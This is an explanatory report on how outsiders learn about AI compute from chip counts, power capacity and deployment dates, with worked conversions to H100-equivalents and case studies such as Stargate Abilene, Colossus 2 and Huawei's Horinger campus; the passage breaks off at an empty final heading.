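# Disclosure of AI compute: chips, power capacity and deployment timing

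## What AI compute is and how outsiders learn of it

Artificial intelligence (AI) compute is the capacity of specialised chips to train and run AI models. Training uses large amounts of data to set a model's internal numbers, and inference means running the finished model for users. Both consist mostly of huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations, so engineers express compute in operations per second. The chips that do this work, called AI chips, include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend.

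Definitions of AI compute vary slightly. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, includes the software that the chips need. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centers in a public database. Its manual, *Methodology*, limits the term to the chips and excludes ordinary computing in the same buildings. The narrower definition is easier to use for counting because software can't be added up.

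Companies own most AI hardware and publish only part of what they know about it. Outsiders learn about it mainly from three figures: the number of chips, the power their sites can supply, and the date the chips start running.

### From a chip to a working site

An AI chip works as part of a server, a computer that also contains ordinary processors (CPUs), memory and networking parts. Servers are grouped in cabinets called racks, because chips that constantly exchange data need to be close together. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack a little over two metres tall that holds 72 GPUs. Its processors draw more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in a data center that does other work.

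Cables and switches connect the racks. An AI supercomputer is a set of AI chips that work as one system over such a network, and one used for training may contain hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *Power, Heat, and Intelligence*, an explainer from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Inference can use the same hardware in more loosely connected groups, which operators expand or shrink with demand.

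Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, and at 100 kilowatts a rack, moving air cannot remove it fast enough. Operators therefore pump a liquid coolant through metal plates on the chips. The coolant passes its heat to water, which carries it to chillers or cooling towers outdoors. Electricity comes from the public grid through a substation, from a power plant on the site (often natural gas turbines), or from both, and diesel generators provide backup. The cooling and power equipment must all be in place before the chips can run, so delivered chips can sit unused in a warehouse, and a finished hall can sit idle until its substation is ready.

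Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more buildings that run AI hardware, are near each other (less than 10 kilometres apart, as a rule of thumb) and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. The buildings don't have to form one network, so a data center may contain several AI supercomputers, or only part of a supercomputer that spans several data centers.

### Who controls each layer

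Stargate Abilene, a campus of eight buildings in Texas, involves at least six companies. Nvidia supplies the chips, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reports that Oracle owns them. According to Baxtel's *OpenAI*, an entry in a trade directory of data centers, Lancium owns the campus, the developer Crusoe built the buildings and leases them to Oracle, which runs the capacity for OpenAI, and AEP Texas is the electricity utility.

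Knowledge of the site is divided in much the same way, so an outsider who hears from only one of the companies involved learns only part of what is there. Nvidia knows what it has shipped, Crusoe knows how much equipment the buildings can power and cool, and the utility knows the size of the grid connection. Oracle can tell which chips are installed and working. Only OpenAI knows in full what it uses them for.

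In Epoch AI's database, "owner" means the owner of the chips, who may neither own nor operate the building. The company that runs the chips may not have paid for them. Oracle (2026) told investors in June that in most of its recent large AI contracts, the customer had either prepaid for the GPUs or bought them and supplied them to Oracle. It valued the hardware under these terms at $75 billion. Joint ventures with outside investors make ownership even harder to determine, so Epoch AI assigns chips by informal judgement rather than strict legal or financial criteria, according to its *FAQ* on chip ownership.

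AI companies may use chips they do not own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind's parent has a vast stock of chips, but Google also rents chips to customers and uses them for its own products, so Google has more compute than Google DeepMind does. A table of chip owners and a table of chip users cover the same chips, so adding them together counts those chips twice. The Abilene chips, for example, appear under Oracle in the table of owners and under OpenAI in the table of users.

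### Measuring computing capacity

AI chips differ so much in speed that simply counting them can mislead. The usual remedy is to convert the count into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs with the same total peak performance.

The conversion depends on a number format. Chips can store a number in 8, 16 or more bits, and with fewer bits they work faster and less precisely, so a figure in operations per second means little without the format. H100e rests on 8-bit operations. The data sheet from NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion of these per second for the H100, with a footnote that the figure assumes sparsity, a technique that speeds up a calculation by skipping some of the zeros in it. Without sparsity the figure halves, to 1,979 trillion, or 1.979 × 10¹⁵. Epoch AI uses the halved figure because, to its knowledge, most training runs at the frontier (those for the most capable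 models) do without sparsity. Hence:

H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so 10,000 of them count as 23,000 H100e. Likewise, a site with a peak of 1.979 × 10²⁰ operations per second has 100,000 H100e, whatever mix of chips it contains. Epoch AI uses 16-bit performance for chips that cannot perform 8-bit operations.

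H100e measures only peak arithmetic performance, so chips with equal ratings can differ in memory and software stability. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic is typically the bottleneck.

### Measuring power

Power is the rate at which equipment uses energy. A data center's power is measured in megawatts (MW, a million watts) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). One megawatt is roughly the average demand of 800 American homes. Energy is measured in megawatt-hours, and a site that draws 1 MW for an hour uses one megawatt-hour.

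A single site has several power figures, each covering more of the site than the last. The narrowest is the chips' thermal design power, which is roughly the most a chip draws for any sustained time (up to 700 watts for an H100). IT power is the peak power available to servers and networking, excluding cooling and other building loads. Facility power is the peak for the whole site, including cooling and losses.

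Epoch AI estimates the steps between these levels from Nvidia's GB200 equipment. Servers need 1.53 times the power of the GPUs inside them, all IT equipment needs 1.14 times the power of the servers, and the facility needs 1.4 times the power of the IT equipment. Take 100,000 GPUs rated at 1 kilowatt each:

- GPUs alone: 100 MW
- servers: 153 MW
- IT power: about 174 MW
- facility power: about 244 MW

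Both 100 MW and 244 MW are correct power figures for this site, but they apply at different levels. A power figure is of little use unless the reader knows which level is meant.

The last multiplier is the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness), which is facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity. A site with 100 MW of IT power and 140 MW of facility power has a peak PUE of 1.4. Without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, and 1.4 for everyone else. Ordinary PUE, which companies publish more often, is the same ratio for energy used over a period, commonly a year. Google's averaged 1.09 in 2025. Peak PUE tends to be somewhat higher because cooling equipment has to be large enough for hot days, when it works hardest.

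Contracted power is power that a company has secured by agreement, whether or not it is available yet. Energized power is connected and available at the site now. A developer with an agreement for 500 MW and one working 100 MW connection has 500 MW of contracted power and 100 MW of energized power.

Utilization is the share of available capacity used over a period. If a site with 100 MW of facility power draws 70 MW on average, its utilization is 70 per cent, and over a year it consumes 70 MW × 8,760 hours, or about 613,000 megawatt-hours. Epoch AI puts typical average consumption at 60 to 80 per cent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

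"Utilization" has other senses too. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, on a "GPU utilization" of 97.9 per cent. He didn't define the term and immediately turned to customers' contract renewals, so he may have meant the share of GPUs that were rented, including any that customers left idle for part of the day.

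### The three figures

The chip count, given by type or in H100e, measures how much hardware there is. Power capacity is how much power that hardware can draw, and it limits how many chips a site can run at once. The operational date is the date on which a stated share of a site's chips can do work. Sources choose different shares, and many do not state one.

At the start of November 2026, Epoch AI put the Abilene site at 1,019,000 H100 equivalents and 824 MW of IT power. Those figures include two buildings, a quarter of the total, whose operational date Epoch inferred from the pace of earlier construction. Oracle had confirmed delivery of the other six in September.

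The dates are the least settled of the three. Crusoe (2025) announced on 30 September 2025 that the first phase of the campus was operating. It also said that the first two buildings had been energized within a year of the start of construction in June 2024, and that Oracle had begun delivering racks in June 2025. Epoch's timeline shows the first building fully operational in late September and the second not until late December. Both accounts can be correct, since a phase can start operating before all of its chips do.

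### Who wants the figures, and who gets to see them

Safety regulators are interested in AI compute because training a frontier model takes a very large amount of it. Knowing who owns or rents that much capacity narrows down who could train the next model.

Governments also want to compare compute across countries. *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, an OECD working paper, offers a method that counts the major providers' cloud regions (physical hubs with hardware for AI work) and groups economies by the compute available in them. The count excludes sites that a company keeps for its own use.

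Grid planners care less about chips than about how many megawatts data centers will need and when. Utilities have to prepare for fast-growing AI demand while national reporting on data center power remains incomplete, according to TechRepublic's *US Moves Toward Mandatory Data Center Energy Reporting as EIA Pilot Expands*. Researchers also have difficulty establishing how much energy AI uses. *Information is Power* (2026), a paper from the US campaign group ARI, cites estimates of the electricity used by one language model query that range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours, depending on the method.

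Investors look mainly at timing, because a cloud company pays for a site long before the site earns rent. Oracle spent $23.7 billion more cash than its operations brought in during its 2026 fiscal year and attributed the shortfall to expanding its cloud infrastructure.

Forecasters use compute to project how large future training runs can be. Epoch AI started from about 100,000 H100e for xAI's model Grok 4 and assumed fivefold growth each year, which gives 2.5 million H100e after two years. Forecasters can use the three figures to assess whether a single site will have that much compute by then.

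What these groups can find out depends on whether a company discloses a figure to the public or reports it to an authority, which may keep the data confidential. Oracle, for example, disclosed that it had delivered more than 300,000 GPUs to AI customers since the end of its 2026 fiscal year, and anyone can compare that number with other evidence.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, is moving toward regular reporting on data centers. It started voluntary pilot surveys in March and identified 196 data center companies to approach (EIA, 2026). The questions cover electricity consumption, PUE and server metrics, according to a letter from EIA to Senator Elizabeth Warren. In November the agency proposed an annual survey of data centers of 1 MW or more, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). Depending on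 the publication rules, such a survey can give a government a good view of individual sites while the public gets only totals or nothing. The same is true of a chip registry, an authority's record of who owns AI chips and where they are.

Data-centre developers apply to local authorities for air-quality permits because diesel generators pollute. Many authorities put these applications online, where analysts read them for the number and size of the generators. Outsiders use documents like these, satellite images and company statements to estimate much of what nobody has disclosed. Their datasets are incomplete. A dataset's coverage is the share of all existing AI compute that it includes. If 10 million H100e exist and a dataset lists 4 million, its coverage is 40 per cent, although the total is usually an estimate too.

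## Chip counts: what they show and what they leave out

An analyst who knows the number and type of chips a company has can calculate their peak computing capacity and the power they would draw at full load. Epoch AI trusts estimates of a site's IT power more when they are based on chip counts than on cooling equipment, though chip counts are harder to get. But published counts seldom include everything these calculations need. Some leave out the type of chip, in others it's unclear what counts as a chip, and many include chips that aren't running.

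### Equal counts of unequal chips

*Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists the specifications of leading chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. The table below uses some of its figures. The fourth column shows how many H100s would match 100,000 of each chip in speed.

| Chip | Release year | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | H100s that match 100,000 chips | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
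|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 32,000 | 40 or 80 | 1,500 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 752 | 76,000 | 128 | 3,200 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 | 100,000 | 80 or 96 | 3,300 |
| AMD MI300X | 2023 | 1,307 | 132,000 | 192 | 5,300 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 228,000 | 192 | 8,000 |

A company with 100,000 B200s has about seven times the capacity of one with 100,000 A100s, which came out four years earlier. The table uses 16-bit arithmetic, but the B200's advantage over the H100 is the same at 8 bits. Lynskey, in *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, lists the B200 at 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so one B200 equals 2.3 H100 equivalents (H100e).

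The Ascend 910C is harder to convert. McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that Huawei's best chips have no native support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, which most frontier training runs use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also counts 8-bit integer operations in its definition of H100e. If a 910C handles 8-bit integers at twice its 16-bit speed, it is worth 0.76 H100e. Counting only its 16-bit speed gives 0.38, so the choice of definition can halve an estimate of Huawei's total output.

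McGuire's comparison of Huawei and Nvidia shows how misleading chip counts can be. For 2025, he assumed 400,000 chips from Huawei, at the high end of public estimates, and 4.5 million from Nvidia. Under these assumptions, Huawei's output was about 9 per cent of Nvidia's by number but less than 3 per cent by computing power. When he doubled Huawei's chip count, its computing power rose to only about 5 per cent of Nvidia's.

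### Dies, packages, superchips and racks

"GPU" has no fixed meaning in Nvidia's recent products. A B200 has two dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) in one package (the finished component that goes on a circuit board). A GB200 superchip joins two of these packages to a CPU. An NVL72 rack can therefore be counted as 36 superchips, 72 packages or 144 dies.

Industry sources sometimes refer to, say, "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips". In Epoch AI's experience, they usually mean 50,000 B200 packages, which come to about 114,000 H100e. The total would be twice as large if they meant superchips, and 8.2 million H100e if they meant racks.

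Nvidia itself has counted GPUs in several ways. In a technical article on Blackwell Ultra, the later version of the B200's generation, it treats the two dies in a package as one GPU. Elsewhere it describes the whole NVL72 rack as "one giant virtual GPU". At its GTC conference in March 2025, Nvidia announced that it would count each die as a GPU, starting with the next generation, Rubin. According to Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) in *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, the first Rubin rack would therefore be called the NVL144, although it would have 72 packages like its predecessor. A later rack with 144 packages of four dies each would be called the NVL576.

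Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, extended the new rule to Blackwell in a keynote that October. In the transcript, *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025), he compared 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, with 20 million Blackwell and early Rubin GPUs through 2026, excluding China from both totals. He mentioned that each Blackwell package held two GPUs, whereas a Hopper package has one die. Counted in packages, the totals are 4 million and 10 million, so the growth is 2.5-fold instead of fivefold.

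Huang also said that Nvidia had already shipped 6 million Blackwells. Epoch AI halves this figure to 3 million before comparing it with its own estimate. The caveat about dies is easily lost in reporting. CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025), for example, reported both the 6 million and the 20 million simply as GPUs.

Dies are the better unit here for judging computing capacity. One B200 die performs about 14 per cent more 8-bit operations per second than an H100, so 6 million dies amount to roughly 6.8 million H100e, and counting them as H100s would cause only a small error. Multiplying the 6 million by the price or power rating of a complete package would cause a much larger one.

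GPUs were counted both by package and by die at the same event. TrendForce (2025) wrote that the Rubin superchip Huang presented had two GPUs with two dies each, while Huang said that a tray with four Rubin packages had eight GPUs. By 2026 Nvidia was again counting packages in its product names. TechRepublic's *Nvidia GTC 2026 Live Blog* (2026) calls the first Rubin rack the NVL72, and Jon Peddie Research (2026) gives 144 GPUs for what appears to be the former NVL576. Anyone adding up figures from both years' announcements, or writing rules for a chip registry, has to establish the unit for each figure separately.

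### Number formats in national totals

A government can avoid the problem of counting different kinds of chips together by publishing their total speed. China does this in EFLOP/s, or 10¹⁸ floating-point operations per second. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a study of China's data center strategy, reports that the country's data centers had 268 EFLOP/s in September 2024, against a goal of 300 for 2025. Both figures are for 32-bit arithmetic.

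Without the numerical precision, a total of 268 EFLOP/s could mean very different amounts of hardware. If the operations were 8-bit, about 135,000 H100s would supply it. At 16 bits it would take about 271,000, because the H100 then works half as fast. If its speed halved again at 32 bits, it would take about 542,000, and more if the speed fell further.

None of these numbers is an estimate of China's AI chips. The official total of 268 EFLOP/s covers data centers in general, and Hanso reports that some of them may have only CPUs. Converting the total into H100e would require knowing what share of it comes from AI chips, and of which types.

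Regional figures are hard to compare because they use different number formats. Hanso's table of Chinese computing hubs gives 22.8 EFLOP/s at 32 bits for Zhangjiakou, near Beijing, and 31 EFLOP/s at 16 bits for the western region of Ningxia. If Ningxia's hardware runs half as fast at 32 bits, it has only 15.5 EFLOP/s in that format, less than Zhangjiakou. The table states no format for several other hubs. The Zhongwei cluster in Ningxia aims for 800 EFLOP/s at 16 bits by 2027, more than two and a half times the national goal for 2025 if one ignores the formats. Hanso found this target in regional government documents, but it seems unfeasible to him.

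American announcements can be just as unclear. Nvidia said in October 2025 that two planned systems for the US Department of Energy, with 110,000 Blackwell GPUs between them, would deliver 2,200 exaflops (EFLOP/s). CRN noted that the company did not specify the number format. Readers can infer the format by dividing the total by the number of GPUs, which gives 20,000 trillion operations per second for each.

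Lynskey lists about 9,000 trillion operations per second for the B200 even at 4 bits, its fastest format. Nvidia's headline speeds usually assume sparsity, which doubles them but which "no one uses", according to Patel and colleagues. The 2,200 exaflops therefore probably refer to 4-bit arithmetic with sparsity. Reading them as ordinary 8-bit operations would give the two systems 1.1 million H100e, but 110,000 B200s are equivalent to about 250,000.

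### What H100e leaves out

H100e removes the ambiguity about formats but doesn't account for memory. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100e because its arithmetic performance is essentially the same as the H100's, but it has 141 GB of memory, compared with the standard H100's 80 GB. Epoch AI calculates that the extra memory alone could justify a price about $4,000 higher.

Memory matters most in inference, where chips often spend more time waiting for data than calculating. The links between chips matter too, as Huang argued in his October keynote. Many large models are divided into parts called "experts", only a few of which process any given piece of text. In a group of eight closely linked GPUs, each may have to hold 32 experts. In a group of 72, each needs to hold only about four, so each expert gets a larger share of its GPU's memory bandwidth.

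According to *NVIDIA at GTC October*, Huang put performance per GPU at ten times that of an H200, citing a SemiAnalysis benchmark. The H100e ratio between the two chips is 2.3. Huang's figure comes from a seller and covers one kind of work, so it can't serve as a general conversion rate, but it suggests that H100e can understate differences in inference capacity severalfold.

Huawei's chips tend to do worse in practice than H100e would suggest. On paper, the Ascend 910C reaches 76 per cent of the H100's 16-bit speed, but in tests by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek it performed about 60 per cent as well as the H100. Blablová and Rahman apply that percentage to the H100's theoretical peak of 989 trillion operations per second, which gives the 910C 593 trillion. They also mention that H100s reached only 700 to 750 trillion in trials. If DeepSeek compared the 910C with H100s running at speeds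 like those, the 910C's real speed was nearer 420 to 450 trillion.

Some of the difficulty comes from software. Developers often say that CANN, Huawei's software for programming its chips, crashes frequently and is poorly documented. ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training, so a Chinese company's H100e total may overstate what it can devote to a large training run.

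### Chips made, delivered and used

Before a chip does any work, the maker has to finish, sell and deliver it, and the buyer has to install it, connect it to power and find a use for it. Published counts come from different points in this sequence.

Some counts include dies that have not been made into finished chips. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but complete only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it was short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged beside the dies. Even at two dies per chip, that many dies would have been enough for 750,000 chips.

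Finished chips may stay in the maker's inventory for a while. Nvidia and AMD report their inventories in dollars, so Epoch AI has to estimate the number of chips from what they cost to make. Epoch AI counts Google's TPUs when they are made, so its figures can't show how long Google takes to start using them.

Reported sales can also include orders that have not been delivered. Automotive Dive reported in March 2025 that Nvidia had sold more than 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs to the four largest US cloud providers since the start of the year. But Nvidia's Blackwell revenue in its first three months of shipments, to the end of January, was $11 billion. At the $33,000 to $42,000 per package that Epoch AI assumes, that equals the price of roughly 300,000 packages. Most of the 3.6 million must have been orders for later delivery, even if Nvidia was counting dies rather than packages.

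Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by January 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. That month, the US government issued a rule permitting such exports case by case. These orders add nothing to China's computing capacity until the exporter gets permission and the chips arrive.

Chips that have been delivered may not be operating yet, either. Amazon announced in February 2026 that 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips, or about 930,000 H100e, had "landed". Epoch AI points out that the word could mean delivered or operational. Amazon also called the chips "fully subscribed", which suggests that customers were already using them.

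The difference between chips delivered and chips running may be large when deliveries are growing. Epoch AI estimates that about 650,000 Trainium2 chips arrived in the second half of 2025, and in its data center estimates it assumes that chips take three months to go from sale to deployment. On that assumption, over 300,000 Trainium2 chips, nearly a quarter of the total, were not yet working at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100e, likewise counts chips that makers have sold or delivered, whether or not they are running.

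Installed capacity may lack customers. A Beijing telecommunications association found in 2025 that three clusters in western China, at Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei, were using only 34 to 41 per cent of their racks. A government plan for 2021 to 2023 had set a target of 60 per cent. Hanso, who cites the finding, attributes the low use partly to local governments that built data centers to get subsidies, with no clear plan for who would use them. Hanso adds that some data centers had hardware or software that could not run customers' jobs, and that moving data across the country was expensive. For some tasks, renting a private line to move the data made up 75 per cent of total cost.

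Low rack use is good evidence of overbuilding but weaker evidence of idle AI chips. Rack use measures how much cabinet space is occupied, and many western data centers store data instead of processing it. An unused rack may never have had a chip in it. Zhongwei now rewards builders only once they have found clients and installed equipment, to stop them from putting up empty shells.

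## Power capacity: what it shows and what it leaves out

Companies usually give the size of a planned AI data center in megawatts or gigawatts, often without saying which chips it will hold. Epoch AI calls power the most important thing to know about an AI data center. A developer has to decide early how much electricity a site will need, because the substation, the cooling and any turbines take a long time to get. The chips are installed last, and may belong to a generation that did not exist when construction began.

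Power is also a rough guide to cost. Epoch AI assumes that each gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for buildings, land and utility works. It applies the same rate to every type of chip because the price of AI chips per watt has barely changed over time. But compute per watt has changed a great deal, so one site can have several times the compute of another with the same power and cost.

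### An upper limit on working hardware

An analyst can estimate how many chips of a given type a site can support by dividing the site's power by the power needed per chip. Using Epoch AI's multipliers for Nvidia's GB200 equipment, a chip rated at 1 kilowatt needs about 1.74 kilowatts of IT power, so one gigawatt of IT power can run at most about 573,000 such chips.

A site may have far fewer chips than its power allows. How many it has depends largely on whether electricity or chips are harder to get. In the United States, electricity is often the obstacle, so a developer who has secured it has good reason to fill the building with chips. In China, the obstacle is the supply of chips. Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), an article in a Hungarian business daily, describes a region of Inner Mongolia that has one of the world's largest local surpluses of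 electricity, although the country can't get enough advanced processors.

The article also cites SemiAnalysis figures that put operating data center capacity at about 24 GW in China and 56 GW in the United States, with roughly 50 GW more under construction or announced in China. Completing all of it would put China ahead of the current US total, but China would still need chips to put in the buildings.

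### What an announced gigawatt can mean

"One gigawatt" may mean IT power or facility power. If it means facility power and the peak PUE is 1.4, only 714 MW reaches the IT equipment, and the maximum number of one-kilowatt chips falls from 573,000 to about 410,000. With a hyperscaler's PUE of 1.2, the maximum would be about 478,000.

Stargate Abilene shows how far apart facility power and IT power can be. Epoch AI compared six sources on the site's facility power, which ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. Eight such buildings come to about 1,180 MW, while Epoch AI estimates the campus's IT power at 824 MW. Oracle could accurately call it a 1.2 GW site or a 0.8 GW site. A cost model from Epoch AI avoids this ambiguity by specifying "1 GW of nameplate capacity for the IT equipment".

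Announcements also mix power that is available now with power a company has planned or contracted. Elon Musk announced in January 2026 that xAI's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, had reached 1 GW. Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images suggested the site had only 350 MW of cooling. By November Epoch AI estimated its IT power at 946 MW, so Musk's figure was much too high for January but roughly right for the end of the year.

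The headline capacity of two Chinese projects includes power that was not yet in use when it was reported. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* cites a Bloomberg report that the developer Z.ai had finished building the 1 GW site but had switched on only part of it. The energy company Envision plans 800 MW of IT capacity by the end of 2027 at Galaxy, a campus in Inner Mongolia. It had built the first 120 MW when SemiAnalysis visited in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*.

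The ranking of the largest sites depends on whether one counts operational or planned capacity. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, ranks first with 1,037 MW of operational IT power. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin isn't among today's five largest, but it has the largest planned capacity, with 2,263 MW expected in 2028, compared with 1,925 MW planned for New Carlisle.

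How much of their contracted power customers must pay for, whether or not they use it, varies by place. Quartz reports that Virginia's regulator approved a rule in November 2025 that makes large customers pay for at least 85 per cent of the distribution and transmission demand they contract for. A customer that contracts for 1,000 MW and draws 400 MW would still pay for 850 MW of distribution and transmission. Such a rule discourages companies from reserving power they don't expect to use.

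A site's grid connection may not be its only power supply. According to TechSpot, xAI first powered Colossus 2 with natural gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. Anyone who looked only at the Tennessee grid connection would have missed them.

Adding up generator capacity can overstate a site's load. Envision's wind farms for the first two phases of Galaxy have a combined capacity of 420 MW, but the expected load is only 240 MW. The extra capacity is needed because wind turbines rarely run at full power. At 40 per cent of capacity, the top of the local range, the wind farms would average 168 MW. Envision wants wind to provide more than 60 per cent of the electricity, which is an average of more than 144 MW if the load is constant, and is adding batteries that can supply power for four hours.

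Sites typically draw an average of 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's database have a combined 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power, so at that rate they would draw about 12 to 16 GW.

Capacity and average draw are easy to confuse. Epoch AI describes New Carlisle on its overview page as "drawing 1,037 MW", but explains in its ranking that this number is capacity, not actual draw. For scale, the ranking also gives San Diego's average demand, which is about 800 MW. New Carlisle's average draw can be estimated by multiplying its IT power by 1.2 to get facility power, then taking 60 to 80 per cent of the result. That gives roughly 750 to 1,000 MW, which is closer to San Diego's average than the 1,037 MW capacity is.

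### Compute per megawatt

Even an exact power figure doesn't show how much computing a site can do. The table divides Epoch AI's estimates of compute by its estimates of IT power, and none of these figures is a company disclosure. The Omaha figures come from *Google Omaha* (2026) and the Horinger figures from *Huawei Horinger* (2026), both by Epoch AI.

| Site | Date | H100e | IT power (MW) | H100e per MW |
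|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Omaha | April 2024 | 40,000 | 79 | 510 |
| Google Omaha | mid-2026 | 199,000 | 237 | 840 |
| Google Omaha | mid-2028 (projected) | 904,000 | 395 | 2,290 |
| Huawei Horinger | November 2026 | 81,000 | 170 | 480 |
| Huawei Horinger | early 2028 (projected) | 141,000 | 351 | 400 |
| Amazon New Carlisle | November 2026 | 818,000 | 1,037 | 790 |
| Colossus 2 | November 2026 | 1,112,000 | 946 | 1,180 |
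| Stargate Abilene | November 2026 | 1,019,000 | 824 | 1,240 |

Amazon's New Carlisle has the most power of any site in the database but ranks third in compute. Colossus 2, an xAI site, has about 9 per cent less power but 36 per cent more compute. Amazon fills its data centers with its own Trainium chips, whereas xAI mainly uses Nvidia's.

Epoch AI expects power at Omaha to rise by two thirds between 2026 and 2028 and compute to rise 4.5-fold. Each building adds the same 79 MW, but later buildings add more compute. The first, which opened in 2024, holds an estimated 40,000 H100e. The second added 48,000, and the third added 111,000 in mid-2026. The fifth would add about 400,000, ten times as much as the first, because Google would fill it with newer TPUs.

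The projection for 2028 is much less certain than the estimate for 2026. In May 2026 Google had not started either of the last two buildings. Epoch AI expects them because there is enough cleared land. It also has to assume which chips Google will install.

Even the current ratios depend on assumptions about chips. At both Omaha and Horinger, Epoch AI first estimated power, mainly from the cooling equipment, and then worked out which chips the owner probably had when each building opened. Epoch AI reckons that its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. An error in the power estimate changes the compute estimate in the same proportion, so it does not affect the ratio. But if Google put older TPUs in the third building than Epoch AI assumes, the figure of 840 is too high.

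Compute per megawatt is rising quickly at the largest sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since mid-2024 the record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months, while the record for compute has doubled every seven. That is growth of about 2.3 times a year for power and 3.3 times for compute, so compute per megawatt has grown by roughly 40 per cent a year. The two records can belong to different sites, as with New Carlisle and Colossus 2, but using a 2026 ratio to convert a 2028 power target into compute will probably give too low a figure for an American site.

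### Huawei's Horinger campus

A Chinese site may need a different ratio. In Epoch AI's November 2026 analysis, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is one of the largest AI data centers in China. They identified four buildings with enough cooling for dense AI hardware and estimated that the three in operation held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

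Together the chips amount to 81,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye checked the estimate against Huawei's sales. The site would have used about 11 per cent of all the 910Cs available by August, which they consider plausible.

The estimate counts each 910C as 0.76 H100e. If it used 0.38, the value based on the chip's 16-bit speed alone, Horinger would have only about 40,000 H100e, or about 240 per megawatt.

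Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger but only 5.6 times as much power, because its chips provide about 2.5 times as much compute per watt. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of the same study, cites SemiAnalysis for the same ratio, saying that a Chinese site would have about 40 per cent of the compute of a leading American site with the same power.

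Comparisons of whole systems support the same conclusion. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs, about five times as many chips as Nvidia's NVL72 rack has, and delivers almost twice the computing performance, according to SemiAnalysis. But it needs about four times the power, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, so it delivers about half as much performance per watt. Huawei can compensate for weaker chips by using more of them where electricity is cheap, as long as it can produce enough.

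Horinger also has several power figures. The cooling equipment on the four buildings suggests 286 MW of IT power. In its database, Epoch AI multiplies this by 76 per cent, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding development zone, and gets about 216 MW. Leaving out the building that isn't running yet brings it down to 170 MW. Xataka also reports 304 MW for the substation and 230 MW for the backup generators, figures that Epoch AI used as cross-checks. Dividing the 81,000 H100e by 286 MW instead of 170 MW would make Huawei's chips look 40 per cent less efficient than Epoch AI estimates.

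Epoch AI projects that compute per megawatt at Horinger will fall by 2028. A further building, with room for 100,000 Ascend 950DT chips, would add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e, or about 270 H100e per megawatt. After the adjustment for empty racks, that is roughly half an H100e per chip, less than the older 910C. McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations likewise found, from Huawei's roadmap, that the company's next chip in 2026 would be less powerful than its best existing one. Epoch AI expects Huawei to keep using older manufacturing processes and to start stacking circuits vertically, its main remedy, only in 2030.

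These numbers help to interpret other Chinese plans. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a site in Inner Mongolia meant to reach gigawatt scale. If each chip needs as much power as Epoch AI's projection for Horinger implies, 160,000 of them would need about 280 MW and provide about 78,000 H100e. A gigawatt of IT power would provide about 270,000 H100e with the same chips, compared with 1.24 million at Abilene's ratio of compute to power.

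### Where power is the better figure

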